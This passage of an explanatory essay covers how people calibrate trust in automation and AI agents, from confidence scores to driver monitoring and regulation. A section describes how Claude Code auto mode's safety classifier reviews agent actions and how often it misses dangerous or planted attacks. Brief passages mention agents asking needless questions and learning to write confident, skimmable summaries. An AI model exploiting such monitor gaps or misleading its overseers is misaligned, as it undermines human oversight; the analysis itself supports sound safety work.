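If someone would otherwise follow 80% of suggestions, multiplying the odds that she follows one by 2.8 raises this to 92%, and multiplying them by 0.6 lowers it to 71%.

People who learned the AI's overall accuracy followed it more in every column by about the same factor, although the increases for wrong suggestions could be due to chance. The general warning lowered trust without improving resolution, and this information raised trust without improving it. Both kinds of score improved resolution where they were accurate, since people followed more of the right suggestions and fewer of the wrong ones. But people became more likely to follow a wrong suggestion if its score was high.

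The overall benefit was small. People with confidence scores were right 82.5% of the time, compared with 79% for those who saw only suggestions and 78% for those without AI. Following the AI every time would have given 80% accuracy, so the group with confidence scores beat it by one case in 40. That margin depends on how many misleading scores the researchers included. If the scores had been high for all eight of the AI's mistakes, they would probably have done more harm than good.

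### Why the score can be wrong in a corner case

Many programs derive their confidence from the same calculation as their answer, so a fault in one is also a fault in the other. Consider a program that decides between "safe" and "dangerous" from a single measurement *x*, and calculates its confidence that the answer is "safe" as

*p* = 1/(1 + *e*^−(*x* − 5))

Suppose the program was trained only on examples with *x* between 0 and 10. It is 88% confident at *x* = 7 and 99.3% confident at *x* = 10. At *x* = 20, twice the highest value in its training, it is 99.99997% confident. Its confidence depends on how far an input lies from the dividing line between the two answers, so it keeps rising with distance even where the program has no data.

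One remedy is a second score that measures how closely an input resembles the training data. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (XAI means explainable AI), used a program that examines pictures of skin for melanoma, a dangerous cancer. They illustrate one kind of case with a melanoma score of 98 out of 100 and a reliability score of only 11. Judging by the melanoma score alone, the patient almost certainly has cancer. But the low reliability score is a sign that the picture is unlike those the program was trained on, so the 98 deserves much less weight.

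Another remedy is to generate artificial examples unlike the training data and train the program to be unsure about them. Behzad and colleagues note that this makes training more complicated. The method also depends on generating examples that are unusual in the right ways.

Neither remedy is likely to help the developer whose settings file is missing. Her agent proposes an ordinary command that it has used many times, so a score based on similarity would be high. The missing file is unusual, but it affects the score only if the program checks for it.

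If the agent displayed its overall success rate (99.85% in the worked example) beside every command, the score would be accurate on average but would not help her identify which commands are more likely to fail.

### Doubt in words

A chatbot's makers need to estimate how uncertain the model is before its wording can show doubt in the right places. Ibrahim and colleagues describe several methods. Some use the probabilities the model assigns to the fragments of text it produces, while others compare several answers to the same question. These methods are promising, but reliable estimates are still harder to get than for older prediction programs.

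In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions with the help of an AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and answered more questions correctly. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect. Expressions of doubt improve resolution only if they appear mainly where the model is likely to be wrong, because a phrase attached to every answer is just a general warning.

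Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that people overestimated the accuracy of language models when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This improvement depends on the model's internal confidence, which is least reliable in corner cases.

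### Describing where the system is weak

A user who knows where a system is likely to fail can be careful even when the system's confidence score is misleadingly high. She needs some idea of the failure boundary, which separates the cases the system gets right from those it gets wrong.

In 2019 Gagan Bansal and colleagues studied which boundaries people can learn from experience. In an online task, people repeatedly decided whether to accept an AI's recommendation about a simple object, and saw the result. They did better when the boundary was easy to describe and when the AI failed consistently on one side of it. A rule such as "it gets small red objects wrong" is easier to learn than a rule with many conditions or one that holds only some of the time.

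A system's limit can be easy to learn but hard to use. For example, some car manuals state a height below which the collision warning may not detect a pedestrian. A driver can't measure a child who steps into the road, so the limit would be more useful if it led to a decision she could make earlier, such as driving slowly and watching closely near a school.

Modern AI systems seldom have a simple boundary between the cases they get right and the cases they get wrong. To find the weak spots of their income predictor, Behzad and colleagues trained a decision tree to recognise its mistakes. A decision tree classifies a case through a series of questions about it. Theirs had 517 nodes, yet it distinguished right predictions from wrong ones only 66% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

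The researchers decided that the whole tree would overwhelm people, so they showed only a summary, such as "AI accuracy for similar individuals: 82.5%". The summary improved people's decisions in some cases, but those who saw it did not report understanding the AI better than the other groups did. That makes sense, because they could tell from the percentage that a prediction was doubtful, but not why. The tree also learned from the predictor's mistakes on existing data, so it could hardly have described a weakness on a kind of case missing from those data.

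Ventura and colleagues tested a broader warning. They recruited 418 people in the UK, who each rated the melanoma program's predictions for 15 pictures. Beforehand, one group saw no example predictions, a second saw confident predictions, a third saw unconfident ones, and a fourth saw one of each. The fifth group also saw one of each, and learned that a small change to a picture, such as rotating, blurring or brightening it, could greatly change the prediction even though the skin was the same.

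The fifth group seems to have understood the warning, because its answers on a check of the instructions differed clearly from those of the other groups. But the warning had small and inconsistent effects on trust. It changed ratings of individual predictions mainly in comparison with the group that saw no examples, and it had no reliable effect on overall trust in the system after the researchers controlled for other differences between people. Whether the examples were confident or unconfident made no difference.

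Ratings also didn't become better calibrated over the 15 pictures. This is weak evidence that people can't learn from experience, because the participants didn't know which predictions were right.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that which pictures people saw mattered more than what they had read beforehand. This result comes partly from how they measured calibration, which was the distance between a person's ratings and the program's performance on the set of pictures that person saw. Suppose everyone rates every prediction at 70, and the program is right 70% of the time in one set and 90% in another. People who saw the first set will look perfectly calibrated and people who saw the second will be 20 points off, although they all gave the same ratings. In the study, the choice of set explained about 31% of the variation in this distance, but only about 6% of the variation in the ratings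 themselves.

The study also averages over each person's predictions, so it provides little evidence about resolution. A person could rate all 15 predictions at 70, or rate the good ones at 90 and the bad ones at 30, and have a similar average. To test whether a warning about blurred pictures works, researchers would need to compare people's trust in predictions from blurred and clear pictures. A useful warning would lower trust in predictions from blurred pictures without changing trust in the rest.

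### Explaining an answer

An explanation can help people catch a mistake if they can compare it with something they know or see for themselves. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that let 193 people make this kind of comparison. In each of 120 missions, they chose between two uncrewed vehicles with help from an automatic aid. The aid compared the vehicles' travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect them. It was also meant to account for hazards such as thunderstorms, but it sometimes omitted a hazard or miscalculated its effect.

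Everyone saw a map of the hazards and the aid's final scores. Half the people also saw a chart of which hazards the aid had counted and how much each had changed the score. They could tell that the aid had made a mistake if a storm on a vehicle's path was missing from the chart. The aid's information was accurate in 90% of missions for some people and in 65% for others.

The fuller explanation helped people use good advice. With it, they accepted a correct recommendation and correctly judged the information behind it 94% of the time, compared with 88% without it. They were also faster, averaging 13.5 seconds for a correct decision instead of 18. But it didn't help them reject wrong advice. Among people with the more reliable aid, those with the fuller explanation rejected 65% of wrong recommendations, and those without it rejected 67%.

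Resolution improved a little, but only because people made better use of correct advice. They still accepted about a third of the wrong recommendations, even though the evidence against them was on the screen. People had up to a minute for each decision, so lack of time doesn't explain this.

Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people looked less closely at the explanation when the aid was usually right. With the less reliable aid and the same explanation, people rejected 76% of wrong recommendations. But the comparison is shaky because reliability had no significant effect on rejections across the whole experiment, and the more reliable aid gave inaccurate information in only 12 missions. Its recommendation was still correct in some of those, so each person had only a few wrong recommendations to catch. The researchers also didn't record where people looked, so they can't tell whether people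 ignored the explanation or misunderstood it.

More detail can also make matters worse. Wischnewski and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which people who could see more of a model's workings were less able to detect and correct its mistakes, possibly because they had too much information to take in.

A useful explanation would give the developer a fact that she can compare with what she expects. If the prompt reads "I am deleting the temporary database left by the tests", she will probably approve it, because that is what she thinks is happening. If it shows that the database contains two million customer records, she will probably stop, because her tests never create more than a few dozen. The second message describes the database instead of the agent's reasons, so it would work even if the agent were confident, as long as the record count came from the database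 itself.

Some designs adjust the explanation to the system's confidence. Ibrahim and colleagues describe one that explains alternative answers when confidence is low and only the leading answer when it is high. This saves reading time in ordinary cases. But when the system is confidently wrong, the user sees only the explanation for the wrong answer.

### Practising with failures

In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested whether people check an automated aid more carefully if they have seen it fail. They trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who experienced rare failures of the aid during training later checked more of the relevant information before accepting its diagnoses, although some complacency remained.

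The researchers counted what people looked at, which is better evidence than a change in trust ratings. But the counts don't show whether people did the extra checks where the aid was most likely to be wrong.

Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021), in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, studied training that described a car's abilities accurately or inaccurately. They modified a car to have either weak steering, which let it drift from side to side in its lane and needed help in curves, or strong steering, which kept it in the centre and handled most curves. They told half of the 96 drivers that they would "likely need to intervene", and the other half that they might need to do so "in rare circumstances". In each half, some drivers got a car that matched the description and others got one that didn't.

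They then drove 36 miles on public roads. Drivers with the optimistic training had about three times the odds of keeping their hands off the wheel most of the time, whichever car they had. This estimate is rough, with a margin of error from no difference to about nine times the odds. The car's actual ability had no detectable effect on whether drivers kept their hands on the wheel.

Next they went onto a test track, where they sometimes texted or watched videos. Halfway through, either their car drifted out of its lane or the car ahead swerved, revealing a slow vehicle. Neither the training nor the car's ability had a detectable effect on how long the danger lasted. This was an imprecise measure of the driver's response because adaptive cruise control could slow the car for the vehicle ahead. Several drivers deliberately waited to "see what the car would do".

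The surprise changed people's behaviour. Afterwards, the odds that they kept their hands off the wheel most of the time fell by about half. They also looked away from the road less while watching videos, by 8 percentage points, although the researchers had told them no more surprises were planned. Their ratings of trust didn't fall significantly, so a study that relied on questionnaires would have missed the effect.

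Russell and colleagues didn't stage a second surprise, so nobody knows whether these drivers would have handled one better. The drivers had certainly learned something, but it may have been only that the car can leave its lane, which would make them better prepared for that failure. To be prepared for an unfamiliar one, they would have to learn that the car can go wrong in ways they haven't seen.

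People seem to have trouble applying what they learn from one failure to related ones. Lee and See reported that when one automatic controller fails, people tend to keep trusting similar ones. The Air France co-pilots had trained separately for unreliable speed readings and for stalls, but this didn't prepare them for both together.

People who see a system handle one situation may wrongly expect it to handle a similar one. Russell and colleagues describe a simulator experiment by Itoh in which some drivers relied on adaptive cruise control to brake for stationary vehicles, which it could not do. Itoh suggested that they expected this because they had repeatedly seen the system slow down behind vehicles that were coming to a stop.

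An experiment could test whether practice carries over to new kinds of failure. One group would practise with a system that never fails, another with repeated examples of one kind of failure, and a third with several kinds. All three would then face a kind of failure that none of them had seen. The researchers would record how many people caught it and how many good outputs they refused. If more people in the third group caught the failure without refusing more good outputs, the group would have learned something general about when to be careful. If they refused more outputs of every kind, good and bad, the practice would have worked like a general warning.

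The effects of instruction can also fade. Russell and colleagues describe another simulator study, by Beggiato and Krems, in which drivers read one of three descriptions of adaptive cruise control. One was correct, one left out possible failures, and one included problems that never happened. The drivers began with different expectations, but with experience their expectations converged on how the system really behaved.

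A driver who has read that her car may miss a stationary vehicle, and who then drives for a year without encountering one, may gradually stop believing the warning. That is reassuring if the warning was wrong, but she can't tell a true warning about a corner case from a false one until the corner case occurs. This is a good reason to repeat practice in handling failures, as airlines do with simulator sessions, instead of giving it only once, when someone starts using the system.

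### When an update moves the weak spots

What a user has learned about a system's weaknesses may no longer hold after an update. In a second paper from 2019, Bansal and colleagues showed that an update can make an AI more accurate and still make the people who use it do worse, if the AI starts making mistakes where they had learned to trust it.

Suppose the old version of the developer's agent gets 90 of 100 tasks right, and all 10 mistakes are in deletions. She knows this, so she checks every deletion and catches every mistake. The new version gets 96 right, including all the deletions, and its four mistakes are all in package installations. She keeps checking only deletions. The agent now makes 60% fewer mistakes, but she misses four instead of none.

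Bansal and colleagues proposed a measure of how well an update preserves what users can rely on:

compatibility = (tasks both versions get right)/(tasks the old version gets right)

In this example it is 86/90, or about 96%. Engineers can train a new version to avoid mistakes that the old one didn't make, though this may reduce overall accuracy. They can also publish a list of tasks the new version does worse on, which would help the developer more than a list of improvements.

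A compatibility score can stay high even when an update makes the system worse in corner cases, because they make up so few of the tasks. In the earlier example, corner cases were 0.2% of uses and the agent succeeded in half of them. If an update made it fail in all of them and changed nothing else, compatibility would still be 99.9%. A user who had handled an unusual situation safely with the old version would have no reason to expect the new one to fail.

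She may also be slow to notice the change through ordinary use. The drivers in Virginia kept their hands on or off the wheel based on what they had learned beforehand, even when their car behaved differently. They drove for only about 45 minutes, and longer use might have corrected their expectations, but mainly about common situations, such as the curves they met repeatedly.

An update happens at a definite time, so the developer can read prompts more carefully for a while afterwards, as she can after changing laptops. However, she will probably stop before she meets a corner case.

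## Sharing and checking the work so that rare failures are caught

Warnings, explanations and training still rely on the user to lower her trust at the right moment and act accordingly. Designers can also change who does which part of the work, so that a rare failure does less harm even when she trusts the system too much. These changes take time, cost money or reduce privacy, and some give her something new to overtrust.

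### Fewer checks in better places

If an agent asks for approval before every action, people spend most of their attention on harmless ones. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, an article about the coding tool Cursor, Gomes and McPeak point out that this makes people less safe, because after enough prompts they stop reading carefully.

*Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (You and Zhou, 2026) describes the design of a home system that recognises medicines and records when someone takes them. It suggests deciding what to automate by how routine an action is and how much harm a mistake could do.

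| | Mistakes do little harm | Mistakes do serious harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Routine action | Act and show the result | Act, with immediate undo or review |
| Unusual action | Act, with an explanation or later review | Ask first |

The study tested three versions of the system with empty or placebo containers. One asked people to confirm each record, one saved it automatically and offered an undo button, and one saved it automatically with no routine way to undo it. Of the 32 people who tried all three, 17 liked the undo version best, 12 preferred to confirm, and 3 preferred full automation. Some older people favoured full automation because poor memory or shaky hands made confirming each record a chore. The study measured preferences, not the number of mistakes. In real use, the undo button would restore the record but could not reverse the swallowing of a pill.

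For the developer, deleting a test database is routine but a mistake is serious, so the recommendation in the table is undo. Undo suits her case better than a rule to ask only about unusual actions, because her data was destroyed by a routine command run in an unusual place. She could undo a deletion if "delete" moved the database to an archive and erased it only after a week.

In the worked example, a user who never checks the agent loses about 1,499 minutes per 1,000 uses, because the agent fails about 1.5 times and she loses 1,000 minutes each time. Suppose she can use the archive to repair a failure in 30 minutes if she notices it in time, and she does so for nine out of ten failures. She then loses an average of 127 minutes per failure, or about 190 minutes in total. When she checked only the corner cases beforehand, the total was 603 minutes, and she had to be able to recognise those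 cases. If she notices only half the failures in time, the total with the archive rises to about 772 minutes, so the archive has to last long enough for someone to notice that the data is missing.

To be able to undo deletions, she has to pay to store an archive, and customer data that she promised to erase stays in it for another week. The archive must also be somewhere the agent can't reach, unlike Grigorev's snapshots. Nobody can undo a sent email, a leaked password or a car crash.

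An agent can also ask for permission less often if the user reviews its plan before it starts, and people reject plans far more readily than permission prompts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) also recommends letting the agent finish a unit of work and then showing all its changes together, so that the user can judge them as a whole. But the paper cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. Reviewing a plan can catch a wrong intention, but the developer's agent had a good plan, which was to run the tests and delete the temporary database. Reviewing it wouldn't reveal that a name in the plan now points somewhere else. Reviewing the changes after the work is finished would be too late if she can't reverse the deletion.

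### How Claude Code's automatic review works

A designer can also give most of the checking to a second program. Claude Code does this in a setting called auto mode, which Anthropic describes in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

The system can read and search files, change files inside the project folder, and do anything the user has allowed with a narrow rule, all without further review. The user can inspect changes to project files later through version control, which keeps a record of earlier versions. All other actions go to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

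The classifier is itself a language model that receives the user's messages and the exact commands the agent has issued, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its earlier commands. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, and the results because an attacker may have planted instructions in a web page or file. But without this information, the classifier can't always determine where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up.

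The review has two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking. If this stage flags the action, the model goes over the same information again, reasoning step by step. It checks the action against more than twenty rules about dangerous behaviour, then a short list of exceptions, then the user's request. A vague request to clean up old branches of code, for example, doesn't count as permission to delete a batch of them.

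A clear request can authorise many risky actions, but Anthropic has since added a category that the classifier should never approve, which covers sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. Organisations can add their own bans, so the developer's employer could forbid the deletion of live databases, although that would help only if the classifier could tell that a database was live.

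When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. If such errors were independent, the chance of it wrongly blocking any given three actions in a row would be about 1 in 16 million. Three blocks in a row therefore almost always mean that the agent keeps trying something doubtful or that the classifier keeps misclassifying the task's actions, and either is a good reason to interrupt the user. But the rule counts only blocks, so it doesn't catch dangerous commands that the classifier allows.

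### Trusting the checker

A user in auto mode doesn't need to trust the agent as much, but she has to trust the classifier, and she has even less chance to learn where the classifier fails. She may see some of the commands it blocks, but she won't see the dangerous ones it wrongly allows unless one does noticeable harm.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 dangerous actions that its agents had attempted during employees' real work, and it missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. Knowing this, users can say more exactly what they are agreeing to.

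Since that test, Anthropic has worked on the classifier with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%, mainly because Anthropic gave it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. The attacks were deliberately malicious, so the 7% is a poor estimate of how often the classifier misses honest mistakes.

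The developer's command would be hard for the classifier to judge. Deleting a database is dangerous, but she asked the agent to delete the test database, so she appears to have consented. The classifier doesn't receive the results of earlier commands, which might have shown that the database was full of customers' records. A record count would probably help both the classifier and the developer more than reasoning for longer about the same command.

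Whether the classifier makes a user safer also depends on how well she checked commands before. Suppose she read every prompt and caught half of the dangerous commands. If she hands the job to a classifier that misses 17%, the share that gets through falls from 50% to 17%. A reviewer who missed only 5% would be worse off if she did the same. Anthropic concedes that for people who review every action carefully, auto mode is "arguably a regression".

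False alarms could lead users to trust the classifier too little. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then in 10,000 actions the classifier would correctly block about 8 and wrongly block about 40. A user who noticed that five blocks in six were mistakes might start to override them. This is less likely because the agent deals with most blocks itself, so she will see few of them. But when Claude Code goes back to manual approval, she has to judge a doubtful command after a long stretch of not needing to follow the work. The classifier has left her out of practice, which is one of Bainbridge's ironies again.

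### An agent that stops to ask

An agent can also limit its own work by stopping when it is unsure. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and that as tasks get more complex, its questions increase faster than users' interruptions do. The company says it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, but warns that Claude may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions.

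The number of questions an agent asks doesn't show whether it asks them when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 tasks and asks a question before 1,000 of the tasks. Its questions would come before about 10 of the mistakes if it asked at random, but might come before 60 if it asked when it was likely to be wrong. Anthropic's figures would be the same in both cases, because they don't link the questions to mistakes.

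When Claude stopped itself, it was offering the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and asking for approval or confirmation before an action in 11%. So most of its stops seem to be about how to do the work, not about danger. When users interrupted Claude, their most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Claude could perhaps have asked for some of that information, though it may have had no way of knowing it was missing. Claude itself sorted the stops and interruptions into these categories, so the percentages are approximate.

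Complexity is also a poor sign of danger in a corner case. The developer's agent was doing a simple job and had no reason to check a database name it had used dozens of times. It would need a rule that makes it stop even when it detects no problem, such as the first time it runs on a new machine or whenever a settings file is missing. The Curiosity rover's safe mode works this way. Such rules cover only the irregularities someone anticipated, and adding many of them would bring back the stream of prompts that people stop reading.

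### Watching the driver and backing her up

A car can't usually stop and wait for an answer, so its designers have tried to make sure the driver is ready. A driver-monitoring system uses sensors in the steering wheel, or a camera pointed at the driver's face, to detect when she stops paying attention. The car can then warn her, give control back to her or take control itself. Researchers call a system "adaptive automation" if it does more or less of the work depending on the person's state or the situation.

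In *Adaptive automation*, Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter (2018) compared two ways of switching control when a driver looks away. They asked 31 people to drive a simulated car at 70 km/h and change a CD six times during each drive. In one version, people steered, and the automation took over if they looked away for more than 1.5 seconds. In another, the automation steered, and it handed control to people when they looked away. This second version resembles what many cars with partial automation do when they switch it off for an inattentive driver.

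The typical driver strayed up to 1.7 metres from the middle of the lane with the automation as a backup, 2.5 metres without automation and 3.1 metres when the automation handed over control. The difference between the last two could be chance. Of the 31 drivers, 22 liked the backup best, but drivers also looked away more when they had it. The automatic steering never failed and there were no obstacles, so the experiment couldn't show what harm that extra inattention might do in a corner case.

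The same group at Delft University of Technology then tested what happens when the automation fails. In *Redesigning Today’s Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control*, Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues (2020) put 91 students in a simple desktop simulator for a drive of less than three minutes. Some supervised the automation, some drove with it as a backup, and some drove without it. Everyone also did a memory task on a laptop. A fallen tree appeared in the lane after about one minute and a stalled motorcycle after two, and the researchers had programmed the automation to drive straight through both.

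People who supervised the automation did not respond to 16 of the 52 obstacles they met (31%). Drivers with the backup failed to notice, or didn't try to avoid, only 3 of 102 (3%). Supervisors were visually distracted 75% of the time, compared with 54% for drivers with the backup and 53% for drivers without automation. Having something to do seems to keep people's eyes on the road.

Drivers with the backup hit 45 of the 102 obstacles, so the 3% is not a crash rate. Those who drove without automation hit none of 24. Cabrall and colleagues attribute 18 of the 45 collisions to faults in the way the automation's parts worked together, and 19 to drivers who tried to avoid the obstacle but couldn't regain control. A backup should give way as soon as the driver steers or brakes, and this one often didn't. For five other collisions, there was no record of whether the driver was aware of the obstacle.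 A programming error also made the system use a four-second look at the road as its test of attention, instead of the intended two seconds, and the motorcycle appeared only about two seconds ahead.

Half of the backup designs took over whenever the driver looked away. The others were more selective and took over only if the car was also about to leave the road or hit something, which reduced the time under automatic control from 56% to 17%. Cabrall and colleagues conclude that this did not reduce safety, based on drivers' ratings and how long the car was off the road. But they also counted collisions, and drivers with the selective designs hit 33 of 50 obstacles, compared with 12 of 52 for the others. This is possibly because the simpler designs slowed the car whenever the driver looked away, which gave the driver more time. Technical faults may also explain some of the difference, but these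 numbers are a poor basis for calling the selective designs safe. The selective designs also depend on the car detecting danger, which it may be unable to do in a corner case.

Supervisors who kept a hand on the wheel failed to respond to 4 of 26 obstacles, compared with 12 of 26 for those who kept their hands off. Volvo's researchers found no such benefit on their test track, where drivers were already looking at the obstacle. The Delft students spent most of the drive looking at a laptop, and a hand on the wheel may have reminded them that they were driving. With 13 people in each group, it is hard to be sure.

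A good driver-monitoring camera might have made Walter Huang put down his phone, but Volvo's result shows that it can't detect when a driver who is watching an obstacle expects the car to brake. The camera also films people in their own cars, and a manufacturer or insurer could use the recordings for other purposes.

### Making people think before they approve

Some designs make people think a little before they can accept a system's proposal. Psychologists call these cognitive forcing functions, and doctors and pilots have long used versions of them, such as checklists. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues found that they reduced over-reliance on an AI's recommendations more than simple explanations did, but people trusted and liked the systems less. The benefit was greatest for people who enjoy hard thinking, so these designs may be least effective for the people least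 inclined to check.

What reviewers have to think about also matters. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, asked 214 people to review five plans that an AI had made for writing tasks, each with a draft based on the plan. Three plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step. Some reviewers first answered questions about the assumptions behind each step, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some had no questions.

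People who considered assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, significantly fewer than people who answered "what if" questions. But the difference between the assumptions group and people who were asked no questions could be due to chance, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the kind of question matters than that asking questions helps at all. The "what if" group accepted the most faulty plans, even though people thought those questions were more helpful. Designers who choose questions by asking users which they like may therefore choose the wrong ones.

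A language model generated the questions about assumptions. In a corner case, the assumption that matters might be that a settings file exists, and a model that generated a question about this could have checked for the file instead.

Mitchell and colleagues propose that users write down their own view before they see the agent's recommendation and, at high-stakes moments, answer a question such as "What assumption does this approval rest on?" They add that if a company treats approvals as a sign of success when it trains an agent, hasty approvals could teach the agent to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Users' reasons would help distinguish considered approvals from reflexive ones.

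Their paper argues for these measures but doesn't test them. The developer might well answer that her approval depends on the database being the temporary one, and then think to check whether it is. If each answer took 30 seconds, answering 50 prompts a day would take 25 minutes, and she would soon be pasting in the same sentence. If the agent asked only before the two actions a day that she couldn't undo, answering would take one minute. Cognitive forcing therefore seems most useful after a designer has removed most of the other prompts.

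### Planting faults to keep people alert

People miss rare things partly because they are rare, and a designer can make them more common by adding fake ones. Airports do this with threat image projection. The software inserts an image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag and then displays whether the screener spotted it.

Laboratory work supports the idea. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, who had shown how often people miss rare targets, reported in 2007 that short practice periods with many targets and full feedback helped people miss fewer of them when targets became rare again. The practice made people more willing to say that a target was there, so designers should also expect more false alarms.

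Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an AI agent's output in the same way. A user who misses one could then take a break, change tasks or be retrained. Employers could do this as safely as Anthropic did in its tester experiment, by changing only the text of a prompt.

In the worked example, the agent fails in 0.15% of uses. If one of the 50 prompts a user sees each day is a planted fault, she will meet a fault in more than 2% of prompts. She also gets feedback that she rarely gets in ordinary use, and her employer can measure how well she checks. If she caught 20 planted faults in a row, the rule of three would put her miss rate for faults of that kind below about 15%.

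Practising on blatant faults would mainly teach the developer to catch blatant faults. To prepare for a case like the lost database, she would need a planted prompt that looks like the one for her daily deletion but has one visible detail out of place, such as the number of records. Nobody could safely plant faults in a car on a public road, so drivers would have to practise in a simulator or on a track.

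Records of missed faults are also a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. If managers use them to judge staff, people may protect their scores by refusing anything that looks slightly odd. An employer would have to count needless refusals as well as misses to notice this.

### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

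*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed these duties. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Article 14 will not cover many of the systems discussed so far, because a coding agent doing ordinary software work isn't normally high-risk and cars come mainly under separate vehicle rules.

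Being aware of automation bias doesn't necessarily protect people from it. The doctors in the ChatGPT trial had trained in using AI, and they still did worse when its advice was wrong. Article 14 doesn't specify what share of failures an overseer must catch or require a trial with staged failures. A company has to document its assessment of the oversight measures its system needs, but a description of the display, the instructions and the stop button would probably be enough. Mitchell and colleagues object that governance frameworks contain little about whether overseers can realistically do what the rules expect of them at each decision.

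For cars, UN Regulation No. 171 covers driver control assistance systems, a category that includes partial driving automation. It came into force in September 2024 in countries that apply the UN's vehicle rules, but the United States isn't one of them. The car must monitor whether the driver is engaged and give stronger warnings if she isn't. Manufacturers must demonstrate the system to an approval authority, with tests on tracks and public roads, and report safety problems after they start selling it.

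This comes closer to requiring evidence, since reports from real use could reveal that drivers aren't coping. But a car can pass a test by sounding an alarm when the driver looks away, and that doesn't show whether she will brake for a stationary vehicle that the car has failed to detect. The regulation sets no minimum share of ordinary drivers who must brake in that situation.

A regulator could ask for that figure. Volvo's researchers got one from 76 drivers in half an hour each, and Anthropic got one for permission prompts. The regulator would have to choose the failures and keep them secret, or companies would prepare their systems and instructions for those cases. It would also have to repeat the test after major updates, and with people who had used the system for months, since new users may be more careful than experienced ones.
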